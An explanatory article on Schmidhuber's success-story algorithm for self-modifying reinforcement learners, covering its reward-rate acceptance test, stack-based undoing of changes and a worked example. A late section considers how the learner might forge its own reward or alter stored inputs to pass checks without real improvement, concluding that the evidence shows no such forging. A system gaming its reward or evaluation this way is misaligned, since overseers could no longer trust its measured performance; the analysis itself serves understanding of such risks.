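# The Fixed Reward-Rate Test in Schmidhuber's Success-Story Algorithm

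## The learner, its single life, and the problem the test was built to solve

The success-story algorithm (SSA) is a procedure in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. Jürgen Schmidhuber and his colleagues developed it from 1994 on, first at the Technical University of Munich and then at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano. It is used with a program that can change its own behaviour, including the way it learns. SSA keeps a change only while the program has received reward faster since that change than since each earlier change that still stands. Otherwise, it restores the old behaviour. The programmer writes this rule in advance, and the learning program has no instruction that alters it.

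### The learner and its policy

The learner runs in an environment, such as a maze or an array of variables that must be set to the right numbers. It executes one instruction after another, and the environment occasionally returns a number, the reward. This continues from time 0 to time T, which Schmidhuber (1994), in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, called the system's "birth" and "death". The learner need not know T in advance. Its cumulative reward R(t) is the total reward it has collected between time 0 and time t, with R(0) = 0, and its goal is to maximize R(T).

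At any moment the past is fixed and only future reward is still open, so what matters along the way is speed. The reward rate between an earlier moment t′ and the present moment t is

(R(t) − R(t′)) / (t − t′).

A learner that had 40 units of reward at step 1,000 and has 100 at step 1,600 has averaged 0.1 units per step over the last 600 steps and 0.0625 over its whole life. Either rate could be taken as its current performance, depending on the starting point t′. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering raised this difficulty in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (1997), asking how many attempts back one should look if a life consists of many attempts with uncertain outcomes. Their answer was to let SSA take its starting points from the learner's own history.

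The part of the learner that can change is its policy, the probabilities with which it selects its next instructions. In the 1994 design these probabilities sit in a row of program cells. Each cell holds a probability distribution over the available instructions, and a pointer marks the cell whose turn it is. A toy policy with three cells and four instructions might look like this, with made-up numbers:

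| Program cell | Add | Jump | Output | IncP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cell 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Cell 3 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Cell 1 after a change | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.125 |

The learner will usually act on its environment through Output when the pointer is at cell 2, and execute Add or IncP when it is at cell 3. In the real system, unlike the toy, most instructions also need arguments, such as which numbers to add, and the learner draws these at random from the cells that follow. It then checks the syntax. If the syntax is valid, the instruction runs and the pointer moves on, or jumps if the instruction was a jump. Otherwise, the pointer goes back to the first cell.

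Most instructions in the language do arithmetic, compare values, copy numbers or act on the environment. Only IncP, which raises one probability in one cell, and DecP, which lowers one, can change probabilities. A third instruction, GetP, can read them. The last row of the table shows cell 1 after IncP has raised the probability of Output with a factor of one half. The other three probabilities have shrunk from 0.25 to 0.125, and Output has the remaining 0.625. IncP and DecP have no effect when a change would push any probability below a small positive minimum, called the probability floor.

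A self-modification is a change to the policy made by an instruction that the policy selected. Since IncP and DecP have their own probabilities in every cell, one self-modification can make later ones more or less likely, or redirect them. The language is also universal, meaning that its instructions can combine into any computable procedure within the limits of the hardware. A sequence that reads a probability, compares recent results and adjusts the probability is a small learning algorithm, and the learner could in principle come to execute far more elaborate ones. The design therefore has no separate layer for learning or for learning how to learn.

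The learner starts with none of this sophistication. At time 0, every possible content of every cell is equally likely, so the first self-modifications happen by chance. In Schmidhuber's first experiment, which had 19 instructions, each instruction had a probability of 1/19.

Besides the program cells, the learner has work cells, which store inputs and intermediate results. Schmidhuber counted these as part of the environment, not the policy. So when SSA restores old probabilities, it leaves the contents of the work cells unchanged, along with everything else in the environment.

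### One life without resets

Most reinforcement learning of the period relied on repeated trials. The experimenter reset everything to the initial state after each trial, so the learner could average over many attempts. Schmidhuber's learner has only one life. A syntax error or a halt instruction sends the pointer back to the first cell but does not reset the storage or the environment.

This holds even for tasks that look like a series of trials to an observer. In the maze task of the 1994 report, the environment moved the learner's agent back to the start field each time it reached the goal. But the clock kept running, and the work cells kept whatever earlier instructions had left in them, so the learner was part of the reason its surroundings kept changing. Ten million steps into another experiment, almost all the work cells, which had started at zero, held quite different integers, some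 of them large.

An observer might also say at some point that the task has changed. Without extra knowledge, though, the learner can't tell whether reward has slowed because of the environment or as a late effect of something it did long ago. Schmidhuber therefore described the learner as having one task throughout, which is to collect reward.

Under these conditions, it is hard to tell whether a self-modification helped. Suppose the learner changes a probability at step 5,000. An experimenter with a resettable system could run it many times from that point, with and without the change, and compare the averages. This learner has no second copy and cannot return to step 5,000. By step 50,000, it has changed other probabilities and filled its storage with other numbers. Its only evidence about the change is the reward per unit time since the change was made, which Schmidhuber and colleagues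 call "only one single training example".

Delay makes that evidence harder to interpret. In the 1994 task of filling an array with numbers, reward arrived once every 1,000 steps. During the first million steps, the learner changed its probabilities 36,729 times, or about 37 times per reward. The reward is a single number, so it doesn't show which of those 37 changes helped. A change can also be useful even if no reward follows immediately. Two changes may help together even when either alone would do harm, so judging the first before the second is made would discard a useful change.

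Early changes also affect later ones. A self-modification that makes IncP more likely in some cell earns no reward directly, so any value it has comes from the self-modifications that follow from it. A method that credited each change only with the reward arriving before the next change would miss that value. Schmidhuber and his colleagues instead credited a change with all the reward collected since it happened, including reward that came after later changes it may have helped bring about. This is a simple way to reward learning that helps later learning, but it also credits a change for successes that later changes produced without its help.

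The established methods did not fit this setting well. Q-learning, probably the best known of them, estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. Schmidhuber and colleagues pointed out that the proofs that such methods converge on good behaviour assume unlimited samples, and usually also that the current input contains everything relevant about the past. The first assumption fails in a finite life, and the second fails in a maze where many places look alike. These methods also left the computing time spent on learning out of the quantity they tried to maximise, even though that time uses up part of a limited life. The criticism is fair, but SSA has no guarantee of speed either, and Schmidhuber and colleagues concede in the same paper that no scheme, including SSA, can promise to find the best policy in a general environment.

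### Why such a learner needs a judge

In a conventional learner, the programmer chooses the rule that changes the policy and can justify trusting it before the program runs. In *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies*, Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph (1997) studied learners for which this is no longer possible. They called a policy "self-modifying" if it contains the modifiable parts of its own learning algorithm. Such a policy is attractive when experience could improve the initial learning method, which has plenty of room for improvement if it starts out random.

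The same freedom lets the learning method get worse. A chance run of IncP instructions could leave a cell selecting a pointless jump almost every time, or could make useful self-modifications rare. The probability floor keeps recovery possible, since every instruction can still be selected, but doesn't make it quick or likely. Without some evaluation of the changes, harmful ones would stay in place as readily as helpful ones. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph proposed SSA as a way to force such a policy to trigger "better and better self-modifications".

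SSA compares the reward rate since a change with the rate since an earlier surviving point, and it undoes failed changes by restoring the old probabilities from a last-in, first-out stack. The comparison uses only the clock and the reward total, so it needs no model of the environment and applies equally to changes produced by a lucky accident or a long computation. SSA can undo changes only to the policy. If the learner has used up something in its environment or blocked its own path, restoring the old probabilities will not repair the damage. Schmidhuber accepted in 1994 that the method controls the probability distributions and can influence the world only through them.

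The test also needs an environment in which the past is some guide to the future. Schmidhuber opened the 1994 report with an argument from algorithmic information theory, which studies how far data can be compressed into short programs. Almost all conceivable tasks have solutions with no exploitable pattern, and the solutions to different tasks of this kind share almost no information, so experience with one doesn't help with the next. If a learner faced only such tasks, SSA would keep testing and undoing changes without the learner improving. Schmidhuber's case for the method rests on the observation that the tasks people care about tend to be far more regular.

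### From the 1987 thesis to the success-story algorithm

Schmidhuber had been working on learners that improve their own learning since his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987). One scheme in the thesis used a genetic algorithm, which breeds programs by mutation and recombination, to evolve better ways of breeding programs, then better ways of finding those, and so on through a growing series of levels. Another tried to combine the levels into a single language that could operate on itself. According to the thesis's abstract, the experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference, and the computers available were far too weak for the second scheme. In 1994 he added the more basic criticism that the thesis had no convincing global method of credit assignment, meaning a sound rule for deciding which changes had helped over the learner's whole life.

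His next attempt, in 1992 and 1993, was a neural network that could run its own procedure for changing its connection weights. Gradient descent, which adjusts numbers step by step to reduce the error, assigned credit at the top level. This required training sequences that the experimenter could repeat, so the method could not take a single unrepeatable life into account. In September 1994 he started instead from Levin search, which tests candidate programs in an order that weighs their probability against their running time. Whenever a program succeeded, he raised the probabilities of its instructions by rule of thumb. Some of the results looked better at first glance than those he later published, but he was dissatisfied because he had no principled way to adjust the probabilities.

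That dissatisfaction led to the report of 24 November 1994, which he revised on 31 January 1995. It introduced the self-modifying learner under the name "incremental self-improvement", together with an "unmodifiable top-level credit assignment strategy" that judged the learner's changes. The judging rule got its own name in June 1995, when Schmidhuber wrote up an invited talk in Hong Kong as a technical note entitled "Environment-independent reinforcement acceleration". He later based a book chapter, *A General Method for Incremental Self-Improvement and Multi-agent Learning in Unrestricted Environments* (Schmidhuber, 1999), on the note and the 1994 report. The abbreviation EIRA appeared in the title of a conference paper, *Solving POMDPs with Levin Search and EIRA* (Wiering and Schmidhuber, 1996). The name that lasted, "success-story algorithm", appeared the same year in *Multi-Agent Learning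 with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber and Zhao, 1996), and both of the 1997 papers adopted it.

These names refer to closely related versions of one idea. In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, Schmidhuber (2020) gives EIRA and the success-story algorithm as two names for the same method. In a one-page summary, *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, Schmidhuber (2011) traced the method back to the 1994 report and then referred readers to the 1997 papers.

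In the 1994 version, the comparison runs after every instruction unless a self-modification sequence is still in progress. In the 1997 journal paper, it runs only at occasional test calls, and SSA can also evaluate learning algorithms supplied by the programmer, such as an adaptive form of Levin search. That paper therefore uses "incremental self-improvement" more narrowly, to mean the version in which the policy contains its own learning instructions.

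The term "payoff" in the 1994 report later became "reward". To measure reward rates, SSA stores pairs, each consisting of a time and the total reward up to that time. Such a pair is called a checkpoint, or a "tag" in the 1997 journal paper. But in the abstract of the 1999 chapter, Schmidhuber used "checkpoint" for the moment when the test takes place.

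## The acceptance test and how failed changes are undone

The acceptance test is SSA's comparison of reward rates, and a test call is a moment when SSA runs it. The test's implementation differs between the 1994 report and the 1997 journal paper, and the 1997 version is easier to follow.

### The 1997 procedure

The stack starts empty, and two kinds of entry go onto it: old policy values and checkpoints. In the 1997 paper by Schmidhuber and colleagues, the program repeats the following cycle from the learner's birth to its death:

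1. The learner selects and executes instructions until a test call is due, or until it selects an instruction that will change the policy.
2. If a test call is due, SSA runs the acceptance test and undoes whatever fails it.
3. If the selected instruction will change the policy, the program first copies the affected parts of the policy onto the stack. Only then does the instruction run.

In a policy made of program cells, a change affects a cell's whole probability distribution, since changing one probability changes the rest. Implementations differ in what triggers a test call, and in some of them the learner can influence the trigger.

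At a test call, let t be the present time, t′ the time of the latest checkpoint and t″ the time of the checkpoint before it. If the stack holds only one checkpoint, t″ is 0. SSA then checks whether

(R(t) − R(t′)) / (t − t′) > (R(t) − R(t″)) / (t − t″).

The left side is the reward rate since the latest checkpoint, and the right side is the rate since the checkpoint before it. With only one checkpoint on the stack, the right side is the learner's average reward rate over its whole life, R(t)/t.

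If the left side is strictly larger, SSA pushes a new checkpoint (t, R(t)) onto the stack and ends the call. Otherwise, it removes every entry above the checkpoint at t′ and restores the old values, returning the policy to its state at t′. It then removes that checkpoint and repeats the test with those that remain. If none remain, it pushes (t, R(t)) and ends the call.

Every call therefore ends with a new checkpoint at the current time, even when SSA has just undone changes. The checkpoint marks the moment just before the learner's next group of changes, so the reward rate since the checkpoint covers everything that has happened since that group began.

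The inequality is strict, so a change survives only if reward comes faster after it than before, and a tie counts as a failure. Suppose a learner earns exactly 0.1 units of reward per step for its whole life. All its reward rates are equal, so at each test call SSA undoes the changes made since the last one, even though none of them did any harm. The same happens before the first reward arrives, when both sides of the inequality are zero.

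### A worked example

Suppose the learner's first test call came at step 100, when its total reward was 10, and the next at step 200, when the total was 30. The stack now holds the checkpoints (100, 10) and (200, 30). Between them are the old values of whatever the learner changed from step 100 to step 200. The learner keeps making changes after step 200 and after each later test call. For simplicity, assume that restoring old values takes no time, although in the real system it does.

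| Test call | Rate since the latest checkpoint | Rate since the one before | What SSA does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 300, total reward 60 | Since 200: 30/100 = 0.30 | Since 100: 50/200 = 0.25 | Adds checkpoint (300, 60) |
| Step 400, total reward 80 | Since 300: 20/100 = 0.20 | Since 200: 50/200 = 0.25 | Undoes the changes since 300 |
| Step 400, second comparison | Since 200: 50/200 = 0.25 | Since 100: 70/300 = 0.233 | Adds checkpoint (400, 80) |
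| Step 600, total reward 90 | Since 400: 10/200 = 0.05 | Since 200: 60/400 = 0.15 | Undoes the changes since 400 |
| Step 600, second comparison | Since 200: 60/400 = 0.15 | Since 100: 80/500 = 0.16 | Undoes the remaining changes since 200 |
| Step 600, third comparison | Since 100: 80/500 = 0.16 | Whole life: 90/600 = 0.15 | Adds checkpoint (600, 90) |

After the call at step 600, only the changes from steps 100 to 200 and any the learner made before step 100 are still in force. The changes from steps 200 to 300 had survived the calls at steps 300 and 400, but they failed at step 600 because the test also counted the slow stretch after step 400 against them.

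The changes from steps 100 to 200 were narrowly kept because the learner had averaged 0.16 units of reward per step since step 100, against 0.15 over its lifetime. The high reward rate between steps 200 and 400 kept the average since step 100 above the lifetime average, even though the learner had earned only 0.05 units per step in its last 200 steps, half its rate in the first 100.

### Why comparing two checkpoints is enough

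Suppose the stack holds V checkpoints, at times t₁ < t₂ < … < t_V, just before SSA adds the new one. Schmidhuber and colleagues state that the following chain of inequalities then holds:

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < … < (R(t) − R(t_V))/(t − t_V).

Under the success-story criterion, the lifetime average reward rate is the lowest, and the rate from each surviving checkpoint to the present is higher than the rate from the checkpoint before it. At step 400 in the example, after SSA had removed the step-300 checkpoint, the rates were 0.20 < 0.233 < 0.25.

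SSA compares only the last two rates in this chain, so it isn't obvious that the others are in order. Every rate is measured up to the present and changes as time passes, so an inequality near the bottom of the stack could have held at the previous test call and failed since. Schmidhuber and colleagues call the result "easy to show" and refer to earlier reports. The proof below and the geometric picture after it are not from their paper, but both follow from the procedure.

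Write r(a, b) for the reward rate between times a and b. The period from t″ to t consists of two parts, one before t′ and one after it, so its rate is the average of the rates in the two parts, weighted by their lengths:

r(t″, t) = [(t′ − t″) · r(t″, t′) + (t − t′) · r(t′, t)] / (t − t″).

The rate r(t″, t) is a weighted average of r(t″, t′) and r(t′, t), so it lies strictly between them when they differ. This means r(t′, t) is greater than r(t″, t) exactly when it is greater than r(t″, t′). The acceptance test is therefore equivalent to checking whether reward has come faster since t′ than it did between t″ and t′. This helps because the interval from t″ to t′ is over, so r(t″, t′) can no longer change.

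The reward rates between neighbouring checkpoints, counting time 0 as the lowest, therefore always increase from the bottom of the stack to the top. With one checkpoint, there is only one rate and nothing to compare. SSA adds a checkpoint above others only after the test has passed, so the newest interval has a higher rate than the one before it. Removing a checkpoint from the top doesn't change the order of the rest.

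If the test passes at time t, the rate from the top checkpoint to t is higher than the rate in every earlier interval. For any checkpoint tᵢ, let tᵢ₋₁ be the one below it, or time 0 if tᵢ is the lowest. Every interval between tᵢ and t has a higher rate than the interval from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ, so the average rate from tᵢ to t is higher too. By the equivalence above, r(tᵢ, t) is greater than r(tᵢ₋₁, t). This is true for every checkpoint, so the whole chain holds.

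The proof doesn't require reward to be positive. If a learner mostly receives penalties, its checkpoints can stay in place as long as the penalties come more and more slowly.

On a plot of total reward against time, the reward rate between two moments is the slope of the straight line joining them. After a successful test, the chain of line segments from the origin through each checkpoint to the present point gets steeper at every checkpoint, so it is convex. When a test call adds a new point, SSA removes checkpoints, latest first, until the chain gets steeper at every remaining checkpoint. If restoring takes no time, the surviving checkpoints are the corners of a string that starts at the origin and is pulled tight underneath all the points recorded at test calls.

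The picture also gives the amount of reward a group of changes needs to survive. To find it, extend the line between two neighbouring checkpoints to the time of the next test call. In the example, before the call at step 600:

- The line from (200, 30) through (400, 80) reaches 130 at step 600. The changes since step 400 needed a total reward above 130.
- The line from (100, 10) through (200, 30) reaches 110. The changes from steps 200 to 300 needed a total above 110.
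- The line from the origin through (100, 10) reaches 60. The changes from steps 100 to 200 needed a total above 60.

The learner had 90. With 120, it would have lost only the changes since step 400.

The same method shows how long past reward can keep a change from being undone. If no more reward arrives after step 600, the total stays at 90, and the line from the origin through (100, 10) reaches 90 at step 900. SSA would undo the changes from steps 100 to 200 at the first test call at or after step 900.

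### The 1994 version

In the 1994 report, Schmidhuber used the start of each self-modification sequence as a checkpoint rather than storing checkpoints separately. A sequence begins with the first probability change after birth or after the previous sequence, and it ends when the learner executes the EndSelfMod instruction. Whenever IncP or DecP changed a cell, the program put one entry on the stack with the current time, the total reward so far, the cell's address, its old distribution, and a pointer to the first change in the same sequence. The bottom of the stack held a permanent entry for time 0 and reward 0.

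SSA made the same comparison, between the reward rate since the start of the latest surviving self-modification sequence and the rate since the start of the one before it, or the lifetime average if there was no earlier one. But it did this after every instruction, except while a self-modification sequence was running.

SSA tested a new sequence as soon as EndSelfMod had run, which made the test much harder to pass. In a task without negative reward, a sequence that ended before any reward arrived had a rate of zero. That could not exceed any earlier rate, so SSA undid the sequence at once.

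Gaps between later rewards also caused problems. In the array-filling task of 1994, reward arrived only once every 1,000 steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learner has earned 10 units every 1,000 steps and has a total of 50 at step 5,000. It then begins a sequence that raises each reward to 12, and ends it just after the reward at step 6,000. The rate since the start of the sequence is now 0.012, while the lifetime average is about 0.0103, so the change passes. The next reward is not due until step 7,000, but both rates keep falling as steps pass. At step 6,200 both have reached 0.01, and SSA undoes the change. If SSA had waited for the next reward, the rate since the start of the sequence would have been 24 units in 2,000 steps, again 0.012, and the lifetime average would have been 0.0106.

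A sequence that began just before a reward had a much better chance of passing the test, because the reward came at the start of its measured time. The 1997 implementation with self-modifying policies largely avoided this effect by calling the test only right after a reward, once the learner had collected a certain number of them.

The two versions also have different guarantees. In 1994, Schmidhuber called a sequence "useful" only if its reward rate had stayed ahead at every moment since it ended. Constant testing enforced this except while another sequence was running, when a rate could fall behind and recover without SSA detecting it. The 1997 paper claims only that the chain of inequalities holds at each test call, which the procedure does ensure.

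Both versions repeat the comparison after undoing changes, because reward can slow so much between calls that more than one group fails. In the worked example, two groups failed at step 600 for this reason, even though restoring took no time. The same could happen in the 1994 version at the end of a long self-modification sequence, since SSA ran no tests during the sequence. Schmidhuber's explanation in 1994 was less basic but also describes something that can happen. Restoring takes time, so an older sequence that had been passing might fail by the time SSA had finished undoing a newer one.

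The 1994 procedure restored one saved distribution at a time and repeated the comparison after each. The comparison usually kept failing until the whole sequence was gone, but if a reward arrived partway through, the procedure could remove the later changes in a sequence and keep the earlier ones. A 2019 re-implementation, described in *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception*, removes a failed sequence in a single step, much as the 1997 procedure removes everything above a failed checkpoint. Removing the whole sequence at once is safer because two of its changes may work well only in combination.

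### Newest first, and in groups

SSA must undo the learner's changes in reverse order, restoring the old values as it goes. In cell 1 of the toy policy, Add, Jump, Output and IncP all start at 0.25. The learner first raises Output, as before, halving the other three probabilities to give (0.125, 0.125, 0.625, 0.125). Later it raises Add in the same way, which gives (0.5625, 0.0625, 0.3125, 0.0625). The stack now holds two saved distributions for this cell, one from before each change.

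If SSA restores the newer saved distribution first, the cell returns to (0.125, 0.125, 0.625, 0.125) and then to four equal probabilities. In the opposite order, the cell would end at (0.125, 0.125, 0.625, 0.125), so the change to Output would remain. SSA also could not undo only the change to Output, because restoring the distribution saved before it would erase the later change to Add as well.

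SSA can undo an old change only after undoing every newer change on the stack. It measures one reward rate for each group of changes made between two test calls, so it keeps or undoes the whole group. Suppose that between two calls the learner makes Output more likely in a cell where that earns reward, and also makes a pointless jump more likely in another cell. SSA undoes both changes if reward slows down overall, and keeps both if it speeds up enough.

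A good group of changes can also fail because of a bad group that came later. In the worked example, the changes from steps 200 to 300 may have been excellent. Reward came at 0.30 units per step while the learner was making them. It slipped to 0.20 over the next 100 steps, and SSA undid the changes from that period. Reward fell steeply, to 0.05, only after step 400, when the learner was making new changes. At step 600 SSA undid those new changes, which might have been enough. But it repeated the comparison immediately, with the slow stretch still included, and undid the older changes too, without first measuring how the learner would do with them alone. More frequent test calls would have detected the slowdown earlier, but SSA would have judged each group on less evidence.

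Schmidhuber relied on this order in 1994 when he discussed what happens if, from an observer's perspective, the task changes. Reward slows down, and SSA undoes the changes that suited the old task, starting with the newest, until the policy contains only what is useful for both tasks. This works well if the learner acquired general habits first and specialised later. If it specialised first and found something generally useful afterwards, SSA has to remove the useful change to reach the specialised one, and the learner then has to make the useful change again. Schmidhuber and colleagues wrote in 1997 that the system "selectively" keeps old changes that are still useful, but the stack allows SSA to select only by age.

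In one of the maze experiments in the 1997 paper, undoing several changes together helped. The learning method, adaptive Levin search, raises the probabilities of the instructions in each program that reaches a goal. After it had found the simplest program for the fifth goal, the policy favoured that program too strongly. The best program for the sixth goal differed only in its final instruction, which had to be a jump instead of a walk followed by a turn. A jump also needs two numbers, so three probability distributions had to change. Too much time passed without enough new reward, and SSA undid changes until the success-story criterion held again. This made jumps more likely, and the search found the sixth goal sooner. SSA had no information about jumps or goals. It restored everything above the failed checkpoints, and the restored probabilities happened to suit the next problem better.

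In the same experiment, SSA removed a large share of all changes. When the experimenters reset the probabilities before each new set of goals, 61 changes remained at the end, compared with 377 in a run without SSA. When they did not reset the probabilities, 63 changes remained, compared with 996 without SSA. Schmidhuber and colleagues concluded that SSA keeps only about 16% of all changes in the first case and 6% in the second. These percentages are rough estimates because the counts without SSA come from separate runs, in which the learner may have made more or fewer changes.

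### Changes that SSA can no longer undo

In the 1997 procedure as printed, SSA cannot undo changes the learner made to itself before the first test call, although Schmidhuber wrote in his 2011 summary that no change is ever too old to be reversed. The first call finds no checkpoint on the stack, so SSA stores one above the old values for any changes already made. SSA restores only what lies above a checkpoint, so it never reaches those values. If every later change fails, the learner returns to the policy it had at its first test call, which may differ from the policy it started with. The 1994 version does not have this gap, because its permanent entry for time 0 lies below the first change.

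SSA also can't restore anything that the program never saved. One of the two designs in *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* lets the learner train a neural network that it uses for perception. The program does not put these training updates on the stack, on the grounds that the training method already evaluates them. In 1994, Schmidhuber suggested that a human teacher might block SSA to protect changes the teacher considered valuable.

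In the 1994 report, Schmidhuber also proposed a circular stack, because a real computer has limited memory and a stack that keeps growing will eventually be full. New entries would then overwrite the oldest ones, starting from the bottom. SSA could still directly undo the most recent changes, up to the capacity of the stack, but older changes would routinely stay in the policy because SSA would no longer have the saved values needed to reverse them.

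Schmidhuber never needed this in his experiments. The stack had room for 10,000 entries and held 185 at the end of the array-filling task. He did find some support for the idea. SSA hardly ever undid changes older than those of the ten most recent surviving sequences, and once the stack held 120 entries, the oldest 100 "appeared extremely safe". But this evidence comes from tasks with a fixed reward rule. Old changes are most likely to become harmful when that rule changes, and Schmidhuber's account of changing tasks depends on SSA being able to undo them.

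Overwriting the bottom of the stack would also affect the test for the changes that remain. The 1994 report does not specify what SSA should compare the oldest remaining checkpoint with. If SSA used the lifetime average, as it does for a single checkpoint, the surviving checkpoints would still form a convex chain, because removing a corner from a convex chain leaves it convex. But the test for the oldest remaining group would be easier to pass. Suppose that in the worked example the checkpoint (100, 10) had been lost before step 600. The changes from steps 200 to 300 would then have needed a total reward above 90 instead of above 110. The learner had exactly 90, so SSA would still have undone them, but it would have kept them if the learner had earned one more unit of reward.

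The learner itself could still reverse a change that had dropped off the stack. Schmidhuber pointed out that later self-modifications can bring back any earlier distribution by raising and lowering the probabilities again. The learner would have to find the right instructions without a saved copy. The correction would also count as a new change, so SSA would keep it only if reward came faster afterwards.

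## Which parts of the criterion the learner could reach

The acceptance test relies on a clock, a running total of reward, a stack of saved values and a rule for comparing reward rates. A learner that could write to any of these could pass the test without earning more reward. For example, it could add a million to the total or replace saved values with ones that are easier to beat. For the 1994 machine, Schmidhuber published the full list of general instructions and the rules for what they may read and write, so readers can check each part.

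### How instructions reach cells and probabilities

The machine's storage is a single row of numbered cells. In the array-filling task there were about 1,100 of them, with addresses from −1,000 to 100. The program cells have the highest addresses, and the rest are work cells. The work cells include input cells, which the environment writes to, and registers, which hold addresses.

An ordinary instruction such as Add may read any cell but may write only to a work cell. If an Add would write its result to a program cell, it fails the syntax check and does not run.

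An argument can only be a number from 0 to 18, which is too small a range to address 1,100 cells directly, so it specifies a register that contains the cell's address. The learner can direct an instruction at any work cell by changing its registers.

The probabilities are not in any of these cells. IncP, DecP and GetP reach them as follows:

- **IncP** raises one probability in one program cell. The learner supplies an amount from 1 to 99, which works as a percentage. IncP multiplies every other probability in the cell by that percentage and gives the remainder to the chosen one. An amount of 50 produces the change in the toy policy, where Output rose from 0.25 to 0.625.
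- **DecP** multiplies the chosen probability by the percentage and scales up the others so that they still add up to 1. With an amount of 50, it would lower Output from 0.25 to 0.125 and raise the other three to about 0.292.
- **GetP** copies a probability into a work cell as a whole number, after multiplying it by 10,000. A probability of 0.25 becomes 2,500.

The self-modifying learner that Schmidhuber and colleagues described in 1997 had even less access. Its only instruction for changing the policy was IncProb, which raises a probability by 15% and rescales the rest. In their function-learning experiment, it had no counterpart to GetP, so it could not read the probabilities it changed.

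### An inventory of the 1994 machine

The table shows what the learner could reach in the array-filling task.

| Part | Can read | Can write | Can influence indirectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards from the environment | Yes, in an input cell | Probably only the number in that cell | Yes, by acting on the environment |
| Total reward R(t) | No, but it can add up the rewards it reads | No | Yes, by earning more or less |
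| Clock | In part, in an input cell | Only the number in that cell | No, it can only choose how to use its time |
| Comparison rule | No | No | Only when it runs, through EndSelfMod |
| Stack pointer | Yes, in an input cell | Only the number in that cell | Yes, by changing probabilities |
| Stack contents | No | No | Yes, because each change adds an entry |
| Policy probabilities | Yes, with GetP | Yes, with IncP and DecP | Yes, when SSA undoes changes |
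| Work cells | Yes | Yes | Yes, by acting on the environment, which writes the inputs |
| Probability floor | No | No | No |

The learner could modify its own policy, including the probabilities of the instructions it used to learn. At one point in the array-filling run, the stack held 167 surviving changes, 5 of which had altered the probability of one such instruction, IncP, in a single program cell.

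The learner could read the clock only in part. Its life lasted a billion steps, but a work cell holds no number larger than 10,000, so the input cell showed the remainder after dividing the time by 10,000. Since rewards arrived every 1,000 steps, this was enough to work out when the next one was due. The learner therefore had the information to begin its self-modification sequences just before a reward, when they had a better chance of passing, though Schmidhuber does not report that it did so.

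The stack pointer is the number of entries on the stack. It rises by one with each probability change and falls when SSA restores old values. A learned procedure could therefore detect that SSA had undone changes, but not which probabilities had changed back or which rates SSA had compared. Schmidhuber intended to add instructions, modelled on GetP, for reading stack entries, but had not built them. Each entry contains a time and the reward total at that time, so with these instructions the learner could have calculated how much reward it needed to keep its latest changes, though it still could not have altered the entries.

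The probability floor was 0.001, so with 19 instructions no probability can exceed 0.982. The floor also prevents the learner from giving up self-modification, because IncP and DecP always keep a combined probability of at least 0.002 in every program cell. The 1997 function-learning experiment had the same floor but only seven instructions, which puts the ceiling at 0.994. In the learner's final program, 15 of the 21 probabilities were at that ceiling.

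A programmer can guarantee more self-modification by duplicating the instructions that perform it, because the probability floor applies to each copy. The basic self-modifying learner in *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* had 11 copies each of IncP and DecP among its 39 instructions. The floor was 0.0005 per instruction, so the copies raised the minimum probability of self-modification in each cell from 0.001 to 0.011.

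### Could the learner forge its own reward?

It is unclear whether the learner could change its own reward in the array-filling task. Every 1,000 steps, the environment counted how many of the 30 variables held their own address and wrote this number, which was the reward, into an input cell. Input cells are work cells, so the learner could overwrite the number. If the program took the reward for R(t) from the same cell, the learner might have been able to set its own reward.

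The total cannot have been in a work cell, because it reached about 18.7 million by the end of the run and a work cell can hold at most 10,000. Schmidhuber does not say how the program updated the total. It may have added the environment's count directly to the total and put a copy in the input cell for the learner to read, or it may have written the count to the input cell first and then read it back. Even in the second case, the learner could have interfered only if it executed an instruction between the writing and the reading.

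The results show no sign that the learner forged rewards. A forged reward could have been as high as 10,000, while the most the learner could earn at one time was 30. Its average reward at the end of the run was about 23.7, and it reached that level gradually as it wrote more variables correctly. The reward total was therefore more likely kept separately, out of the learner's reach, although the learner may never have discovered how to forge rewards.

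The maze task in the same report supports that reading. An input cell held 1 when the agent was on the goal field and 0 otherwise, but reaching the goal earned a reward of 100, so the program was not simply copying the reward from the cell. In another maze run, Schmidhuber deliberately corrupted the inputs, and the learner still found shorter and shorter paths.

*Learning to learn with active adaptive perception*, the 2019 re-implementation, is clearer about what the learner could reach. The program refreshes the input cells in every cycle, and a separate evaluation module handles the reward total.

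If the learner can overwrite only its own copy of the reward, it gains nothing in the test, but it can still mislead itself. Suppose it has learned a procedure that reads the reward cell and raises the probability of the instructions it ran before a high reward. A stray number in the cell would make this procedure strengthen the wrong instructions. The learner would then earn less real reward, and the loss would count against the changes in SSA's test.

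The function-learning experiment that Schmidhuber and colleagues ran in 1997 raises a similar question. The environment put three random numbers, x, y and z, into work cells 0, 1 and 2. The learner earned a reward of 1 if work cell 6 held a value within 0.0001 of the right answer. The target function was first x + y, then x + y − z, and then the second, fourth and eighth powers of x + y − z.

The learner could write to all of these cells. If the environment had calculated the right answer from the current contents of cells 0 to 2, the learner could have solved every function after the first with two instructions. One would have replaced z with x + y, making the right answer always zero, and the other would have set cell 6 to zero.

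The learner's final program did the genuine calculation in five instructions and wrote only to cell 6. This suggests that the environment kept its own record of x, y and z, but the evidence is weak because the genuine calculation is so short. Computing x + y − z takes only two instructions, and each harder function needs just one more multiplication. A learner that found this solution first would have had little reason to try changing the stored values of x, y and z.

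### What remains after SSA undoes a change

Because SSA restores only probabilities, the numbers that a rejected change left in work cells can affect later learning. Suppose a register contains 80, so a particular IncP changes program cell 80 when the learner draws it. A self-modification then makes a copying instruction more likely, and that instruction overwrites the register with 90. Reward slows down, and SSA restores the old probabilities. The register still contains 90, so the same IncP now changes program cell 90, even though the policy is the same as before.

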